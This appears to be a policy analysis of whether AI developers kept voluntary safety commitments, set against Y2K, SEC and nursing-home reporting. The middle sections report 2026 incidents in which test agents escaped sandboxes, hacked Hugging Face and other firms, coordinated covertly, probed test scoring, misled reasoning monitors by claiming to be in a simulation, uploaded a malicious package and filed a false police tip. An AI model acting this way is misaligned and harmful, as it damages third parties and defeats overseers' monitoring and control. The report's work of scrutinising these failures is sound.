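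That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both rankings depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company's position in either ranking may therefore reflect its openness more than its safety. Two ratings of pandemic preparedness that drew on overlapping evidence also agreed with each other, but neither predicted COVID deaths well.

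### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can look for the frameworks that were due before the Paris summit of February 2025.

Several companies published their frameworks at the last moment. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had just published theirs. xAI's was only a draft, and the version cited in the AI Safety Index is dated 20 August 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker that checked companies' progress after the deadline and found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

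More frameworks followed, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 eventual signatories as having published one. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The other two are debatable. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, for a total of eight out of 20.

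The deadline seems to have had some effect, since five companies published frameworks around the time of the summit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found in a November update that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks that year. But companies that missed the deadline faced no obvious penalty. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. These are the clearest broken promises in the record, because the date was fixed and the result is public.

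Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said its customers can decide how to deploy a model and build in the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about some indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Signatories promised to assess dangers before release, and doing so matters more for a company like Mistral because it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

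According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing the frameworks they published, while Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs. Anthropic's status is based on its own answer to the survey, so it is another self-reported claim.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is computing power, in practice time on specialised chips.) OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

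Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. They said that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

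OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's posts. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They also described a plan to rely more on testing models in development and less on theoretical work about future ones.

The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly over four years, the team should have received about 4% in its ten months. Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

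That would be too little on every reading except the last, and that reading became hard to believe when OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI could still argue that it promised the computing power to a field of research, not to one team, so other safety work should count until July 2027. To support this, it would need to publish how much computing power that work has used. On the present evidence, OpenAI probably broke its promise.

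Most of that evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom said they feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that allowed it to cancel their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork. But such an agreement can deter employees from revealing a broken promise even if the company never enforces it.

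### Promises that changed before they came due

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the institute's reviewers said the company had retreated from committing to pause unilaterally to committing to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own, and they criticised the exception for rivals' conduct in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

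There is a reasonable argument for such changes. Wildeford describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all moved carefully, but any company that does so alone falls behind. If one developer paused while its rivals carried on, the world might be no safer. It is also more honest for a developer that has realised it would not pause alone to say so than to leave the old promise in place.

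But the old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep. If every framework contains an exception for what rivals do, each company can use the others' conduct to justify its own, and a reviewer warned that this encourages a race to the bottom. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, which has no exception for competitors' conduct. Revising its own framework doesn't release a company from that promise.

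Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter or broader. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using models inside the company. Anthropic's includes commitments to outside reviews, and Meta's describes in more detail how it identifies risks. These improvements burden a company much less than stopping work on its best model would, and all four companies have loosened their promises to do that.

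Revisions to a safety framework can make a company's record look better than it is. Suppose a company makes ten promises, drops three shortly before they would have constrained it, and keeps the other seven. An auditor who compares its conduct with the current framework will find that it kept every promise, although it kept only seven of the original ten. Outsiders therefore need the old versions as well as the new one. This applies to OpenAI, which was rewriting its framework in August 2026, shortly before it released the first model that it rated Critical. The timing doesn't show that the new rules are weaker, and outsiders would have to compare the two texts to find out whether they are.

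In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed this commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford thinks the change may have been justified, but points out that companies can withdraw voluntary commitments at any time with few immediate consequences. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

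### Promises too vague to break

Some commitments are so loosely worded that almost any conduct would satisfy them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

The White House commitments had the same weakness. One was to protect children, with no indication of how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it worked with two child protection organisations. They also noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there, so another scorer could reasonably have withheld the point.

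A promise can also depend on conditions that may never arise. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. If five companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all five would agree would be about a third. Without such an agreement, a company that continues development does not break its promise. The proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

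Sometimes a promise is clear enough, but the report on whether it was kept is too vague to check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models, flaws in them and dangerous new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the agreement, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information. It did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared. The announcement may be true, but outsiders can't tell how much information the companies shared.

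A company may also keep a narrow promise that doesn't cover a related danger. The first White House commitments were meant to ensure that products were safe before public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". That schedule is compatible with a promise about public release, but OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use, so the others may have done no better.

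### What holding back a model would show

If a developer shelved a finished model because it did badly in safety tests, that would be better evidence than any statement in a framework, because the company would give up revenue and let competitors get ahead. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised, so even a company that cared little about safety might hold such a model back for commercial reasons.

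Suppose a careful company would shelve such a model 90% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. An observer who was initially 50% confident that a company was careful should become about 69% confident if it shelved the model. Shelving a model that customers would have liked, but that could have helped someone build a biological weapon, would be stronger evidence that the company was careful, because a careless company would have had little reason to do it.

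OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. But its models had already broken into Hugging Face's systems by then, so even a careless developer might have paused.

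## What did the AI security incidents of 2026 show about claimed safeguards?

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI models reached real outside systems during tests. When developers measure how well a model can hack, they usually switch off some of its safeguards to see its full ability. They then rely on isolation, monitoring and staff who can step in, and the incidents were an unplanned test of those defences.

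### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default and round-the-clock incident response. Two days earlier, OpenAI's agents had got around such a restriction and reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The framework's wording was still accurate, since the sandboxes did restrict connections by default, but readers would naturally have assumed that the restriction worked.

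Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had also been leaving each other messages since 12 May. On 27 June on-call staff followed a security alert to this improvised message board and to a hacking test whose agents were using it. They advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff then rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

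OpenAI did have people on call, as it had claimed, but they made the wrong decision. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed, although one team had seen it in late May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. At the Pentagon, bad news about Y2K repairs had also failed to reach the people who needed it.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July and found that they were probably investigating the same agents. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, 56 days after the agents first reached the internet without permission.

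In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems, but did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. Those warnings became public on 26 August with the technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

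OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is less reassuring because OpenAI had by then used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the test continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the break-in.

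OpenAI has since changed the rule for such decisions. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This might have stopped the test on 27 June, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, because staff had already worked out that the activity was real. The company also restricted access to the research model that did most of the damage, added network barriers and began to require monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. These are new readiness claims, and some of the measures were unfinished in August, including a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

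Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating part of what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the agents' aim was to get the answers to the test, but METR found that their main aim was to learn how it was scored.

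OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The report is still good evidence about what the agents did. But METR did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the report can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of why staff missed the warnings.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and published them on 30 July. The earliest happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for at least twelve weeks. The two victims it managed to reach had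 not noticed anything either.

Anthropic's most relevant claim before the incidents was one it made to the models themselves. It told them in the instructions for each test that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. Anthropic was almost certainly mistaken rather than lying, since it gained nothing from leaving the connection open. Like the US Central Command before 2000, it relied on systems that someone else ran.

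Anthropic's public claims had been narrower. In April it described how it monitored its internal coding agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it admitted that this work had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Both companies had therefore watched their coding agents more closely than their hacking tests, where they had deliberately removed other safeguards.

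In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the probability of catastrophic outcomes at "very low but not negligible", according to the news site SOFX. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The break-in doesn't refute the rating, because it fell far short of a catastrophe. But much of Anthropic's confidence rested on similar models having been widely used without signs of intentional misbehaviour, which is reassuring only if someone has looked hard for those signs.

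Anthropic's first disclosure left out the January case because its July search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for an investigation METR was preparing, so the outside check helped even before it began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and reported on 9 September that it had found no further cases as serious.

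In its September report, Anthropic also withdrew some of the July report's more comforting conclusions. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. It now concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic had also been encouraged that its newest model stopped on its own when it realised it had reached a real system. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the test, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.

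Anthropic said it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a reasonable excuse for errors in a report written within a week. But its corrections made it look worse, and the details OpenAI added in August made OpenAI look worse too. These revisions are a reason to treat a developer's first account of an incident as provisional and probably too favourable, though they don't prove dishonesty, just as the optimistic errors in the Pentagon's Y2K reports didn't.

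Anthropic also published a test in which some of its new monitors failed. Those that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor. Anthropic reported that another set of monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour, and this result is easier to believe because the company also disclosed the failure.

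Anthropic paused the affected kinds of tests and introduced the blocking monitors. It also asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model explicitly what it may attack. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and lets staff share confidential information, so METR should be able to investigate more deeply than it did in its six days at OpenAI.

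### The false police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed some less serious incidents. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to finish a task. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

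On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

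The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. If Anthropic noticed the tip in late September, its monitoring was slow but its reporting was fairly prompt. If it noticed in July, most of the delay was in reporting. The total doesn't show which failure occurred, and the two need different remedies.

The tip does not contradict what Anthropic reported after the September search, which was that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity, because Anthropic considered this one less severe. But Anthropic set that threshold itself, and a police force or a victim's family might have set it lower. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October review.

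Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Four leading developers have now had such failures, so it is hard to blame one company's carelessness.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time before the developer noticed | Time from noticing to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 8 days to an alert, 9 to make the connection | 1 day after making the connection |
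| Claude's first three disclosed break-ins, from April | Anthropic | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| Claude's fourth disclosed break-in, January | Anthropic | At least 6 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Claude's false police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | 81 days at most | At least 2 days |

### Were the claims wrong, or did self-reporting work?

The incidents showed that Anthropic was wrong to say its models had no internet access. OpenAI's published claim about containment was literally true, but it described a control without showing that the control would hold. Outsiders who relied on either developer would have been too confident that a model under test could not reach them.

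The incidents provide less evidence about the safeguards on released products, because both companies had deliberately switched many of them off. Both report, based on their own tests, that these safeguards would have blocked or flagged much of the dangerous behaviour, but the break-ins do not contradict those reports.

Much of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies responsible, which supports a more favourable reading, that self-reporting worked. But disclosure is weaker evidence of this when a company could expect to be identified anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found traces that pointed to OpenAI, so even a secretive company in OpenAI's position might have come forward.

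Suppose a candid company would disclose such an incident 95% of the time and a secretive one 80% of the time. An observer who was 50% confident that OpenAI was candid should become only about 54% confident after its announcement. Now suppose the victims have noticed nothing, and a candid company would disclose the incident 80% of the time and a secretive one 20% of the time. The observer's confidence should then rise from 50% to 80%. Anthropic's July disclosure was closer to this second case, so it is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement.

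Even so, Anthropic had reasons other than candour to speak up. Its partner and many employees knew about the incidents and might have revealed them, and OpenAI's announcement had made such an admission less damaging. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of more break-ins than OpenAI, and asks whether the disclosure was partly marketing.

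Developers were slow to find serious failures, but they did report them, sometimes within days of finding them. Their reports of failures are therefore more reliable evidence than a lack of reports, which may only mean that they haven't found a failure yet.

### Why candour looks like failure

The number of incidents a developer announces depends on how many it has, how many it finds and how many of those it publishes. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes one. The first appears eight times as dangerous, although its models behaved no worse and its monitoring was much better. Nursing homes' published fall rates had the same defect.

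Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four because it kept looking. If it had never searched, it could have honestly reported none. When a developer has disclosed no incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it had none, didn't look, or is hiding what it found.

Developers that disclose incidents can also face criticism and lawsuits. After Anthropic told the police about the false tip, Landymore (2026) covered the story under the headline *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November. Some of this criticism is deserved, and a company should not escape blame for a break-in by announcing it. But if the public criticises only the developers that disclose, the others learn not to disclose.

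METR, an outside investigator, acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. This gave it a reason to be tactful that was unrelated to the facts of the case, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

No one can calculate a failure rate from these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in is one failure if we count incidents, but about 700 if we count the agents that joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. In July Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were attempts at the same test, and the search had missed other runs with internet access.

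The Anthropic figure shows why a low failure rate can be poor reassurance across so many runs. If each run independently had a one in 23,500 chance of ending in a break-in, a developer that carried out 141,006 runs should expect six break-ins and would have about a one in 400 chance of having none.

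## What must a disclosure contain to be checkable?

A failure rate for the 2026 incidents depends on whether one counts incidents, agents or test runs. The unit matters just as much when an organisation reports progress. In 1998 the Pentagon's progress report on its mainframe computers misled readers, even though its figure was precise and recent and auditors did not dispute it.

### Counting products instead of working systems

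The Defense Information Systems Agency ran 16 computing centres for the armed forces. Each customer's application and data ran in a separate domain, along with the operating software they needed. In April 1998 the agency rated 60% of about 2,000 operating software products ready for the year 2000. But the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Megacenters Year 2000 Program* (1998) found that none of the domains at the centres the auditors visited was ready.

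Both figures could be true because a domain is ready only when all its products are. If a domain uses 20 products and each has a 60% chance of being compliant, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are compliant is about one in 27,000. Even if 99% of products were compliant, nearly one domain in five would use a noncompliant one. Real domains shared many products, so these odds are only illustrative.

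The agency had also counted a product as ready if a compliant version existed, whether or not anyone had installed it. Installing it required cooperation from the military offices that wrote the applications, and some of those applications still depended on old versions. The status reports left out this joint work. The Pentagon's quarterly report to the White House gave even less detail, since it counted all the computing centres as one of the agency's 60 critical systems.

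At the auditors' request, the agency agreed to report by domain, list the applications that each domain affected, and show whether the offices had agreed on a schedule. The defense secretary also barred spending on the domains of users that had failed to sign a testing agreement by 1 October, and ordered the agency to list those users, which let officials see who was holding up the work.

### What the SEC asked companies to disclose

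The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, found it easier to get companies to mention Y2K than to get them to give useful detail about it. Only 10% of annual reports filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000". After the SEC's staff issued guidance, the share rose to 70% in 1998. But when the staff read the disclosures of 1,023 companies, they found that many lacked the detail investors would expect.

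In August 1998 the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* told companies for which Y2K was a material issue to disclose their state of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. It asked for figures where practicable. Companies were to state which phase of the repairs they had reached and define that phase. The SEC also urged them to consider disclosing what percentage of their systems they had tested and verified, and how. A company without a contingency plan had to say so and state whether and when it would have one.

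The SEC also made it harder for companies to avoid disclosure by assuming their repairs would work. Unless a company had clear evidence that it was ready, it had to assume its repairs would fail and consider the consequences when deciding whether Y2K was material. The rule was weaker for suppliers' readiness, because a company could rely on their written assurances. Such assurances could be wrong, as some medical device makers' certifications had turned out to be.

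The SEC suggested that companies use charts so that investors could follow one company over time and compare it with others. But in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure* (November 1998), the SEC told companies not to treat its guidance as a checklist and declined to give an example of a good disclosure, partly because companies might copy it. Any company can write that it is making good progress, so copying is a greater danger with prose than with a table showing the percentage of systems tested, where each company has to supply its own number.

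### Replacing self-reports with payroll records

Medicare rates nursing homes partly on their staffing. Until April 2018, it relied on the homes' own reports of how many staff they had in the two weeks before an inspection, and then it switched to daily payroll records. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* found that, among more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and that the average decrease was 12%.

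Some of the difference came from the choice of dates. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) quotes David Grabowski, a Harvard researcher who studied the payroll records and found that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterward. A home could therefore have reported its staffing honestly and still given families a false impression of an ordinary week.

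Another reason the 12% doesn't measure dishonesty is that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, as Medicare warned. A nursing home trade group likened comparing them to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports objections that the payroll system deducts meal breaks and may miss salaried employees' extra hours.

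Daily records also revealed problems that an accurate average would have hidden. At Beechtree, a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, payroll records showed about the same staffing as the home had reported, and Medicare gave it four stars out of five for staffing. But it had one aide for every eight residents on its best days and one for every 18 on its worst. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of nursing homes nationwide had at least one day without a registered nurse.

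Nursing homes still report the payroll data themselves, but the data are harder to fake because a home that invents a nurse must also invent records of the nurse's pay. *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks* explains that homes must report each employee's hours from payroll and contract records that an auditor can inspect.

AI developers keep comparable records, such as logs of chip use and time-stamped security alerts, for their own purposes. The logs could show how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety team, and the alerts could show when staff first noticed an incident.

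### Seven features of a checkable disclosure

These cases and the earlier Y2K audits suggest seven features that a disclosure needs.

| Feature | What went wrong without it | What an AI developer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed definition | Pentagon managers counted untested systems as "compliant" | The exact result that counts as crossing a threshold, and a record of any change to it |
| A full list of what the claim covers | The Commerce Department left out some critical census systems | Every model covered, including those used only inside the company, and every test run |
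| Results by item | The Pentagon's mainframe figure hid the fact that no domain was ready | A result for each test and model version, and for the safeguards working together |
| Test evidence | Commerce staff declared systems compliant with little documentation | The method, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use |
| A date | Nursing homes reported on the weeks when they had the most staff | When each test took place and what has changed since |
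| Known failures | Y2K surveys and certificates left out unfinished repairs | Failed tests, tests the developer skipped and disagreements among staff |
| A named person responsible | Nobody was in charge of a whole mainframe domain | The official who approved the claim and must correct it if it proves wrong |

A company can provide all seven items and still lie. But a detailed false claim is easier to expose than a vague one, because a single log entry, repeated test or employee may contradict it. The full list also guards against selective reporting, because readers can see how many results the developer left out.

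### How vague are the safety frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and how it makes and oversees decisions. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something.

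Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A framework combining the best text from all twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another.

The frameworks did especially badly on finding new kinds of risk, where nine scored zero and none scored above 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No framework scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate.

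None of the companies stated what probability of a given level of harm they would consider unacceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, quantifies severe harm but gives no acceptable probability for it. OpenAI could therefore accept a one in 100 chance of such harm, or only a one in a million chance, without contradicting its definition.

Other passages depend on undefined terms. In many frameworks, companies say they will act "as appropriate", or set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without specifying how much help is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to letting outsiders hold companies accountable.

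Two frameworks became vaguer during the study. Google DeepMind's had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. Outsiders could spot the discrepancy only because the draft had been specific.

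The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company that ignored its own detailed promises would score well, and one with good practices would score badly if its framework was terse. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the assessment closed. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

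### Rewriting a vague commitment

Google DeepMind's framework refers to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The sentence doesn't specify who decides, what evidence would make an update necessary or how soon it must follow, so Google DeepMind could leave a safety case unchanged for years without breaking this commitment.

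A checkable version might read:

> Every 90 days while a model is on sale, our head of safety will have testers make 1,000 jailbreak attempts against the current version, using a published method and with all safeguards switched on. If more than ten attempts succeed, we will revise the safety case within 14 days or withdraw the model. After every round we will publish the date, the model version and the number of successes.

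The numbers are illustrative. Anyone could check whether the company had published its results on time, but checking whether the results were true would require access to the company's records or an independent repeat of the test.

The number of attempts matters because a small test can't establish that jailbreaks rarely succeed. If 20 jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 failed attempts in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

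The safeguards need to be tested together because a single layer may be enough to stop an attack, whereas a mainframe domain needed every product to work. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak test. If other safeguards stopped nine in ten of those, fewer than 1% of the test's requests would get through, and the refusal rate alone would make the whole system look worse than it was.

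### Reporting tests of dangerous capabilities

Test results need as much detail as promises do. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests made up of set questions, and they expect it could be extended to other areas, such as hacking.

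Under the standard, a developer should report the exact model version, the number of questions and test runs, the safeguards in use, a sample question with the model's answer, and how human experts did on the same test. These details can change what a score means. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and experts answer 70%. If the test had 20 questions, the model's true rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so it might be better than the experts. With 500 questions, the range would narrow to about 56% to 64%, which is below the experts' score.

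A developer should also say what result would have changed its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before the test. Otherwise it could see a worrying score and then decide it was acceptable. It should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before the decision to release the model, and whether they disagreed about them. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, the standard rates the reporting, not the test. A developer could report a poor test perfectly, but readers would then have the information to recognise that it was poor.

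Current reports often fall short of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies usually published the results of risk tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap led OpenAI to build a new hacking test for Astra.

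Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, customers and investors are not treating every gap in disclosure as bad news, contrary to what the theory of unravelling assumes.

The average had been 58 in the previous edition, but some of the fall may be due to changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025. Because the indicators changed, the averages don't show how much of the fall came from such withdrawals.

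A high score on the index doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. The index also awards points for disclosing things like water use and the cost of building a model.

### The developers' case for vagueness

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Descriptions of filters could help attackers, and sample questions about biological weapons may be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer would then include a statement from that body in its report.

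Some confidential channels already exist. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to its AI Office, and G42 has committed to giving the United Arab Emirates government more detailed information than it publishes. But confidential disclosure helps the public only if the recipient makes a public statement about it. A useful statement would specify which records the recipient saw, what it checked and what the developer withheld.

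Security concerns don't fully explain why some disclosures are vague. Amazon's framework describes the company's protections against theft over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI's framework says only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". If Amazon can publish that much without undue risk, xAI could probably publish more than it does.

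Companies can reasonably object that publishing details of their training data or computing power could help competitors. IBM disclosed six items that no other company in the index did, but it may have less to lose than companies competing to build the most capable model. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for not saying who makes a decision. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", although the councils' names would probably be of little use to a competitor.

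The objection that AI research moves too fast for fixed rules is harder to answer. A threshold that looks sensible one year may be wrong the next. For some dangers, such as losing control of a model, nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. A rigid rule might also tempt staff to rate a model as less dangerous than it is, to avoid triggering a response they think is unnecessary.

A company can change a precise commitment openly by keeping the old text online, marking what changed and explaining why. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Outsiders who disagreed with the decision could still see what the company had changed.

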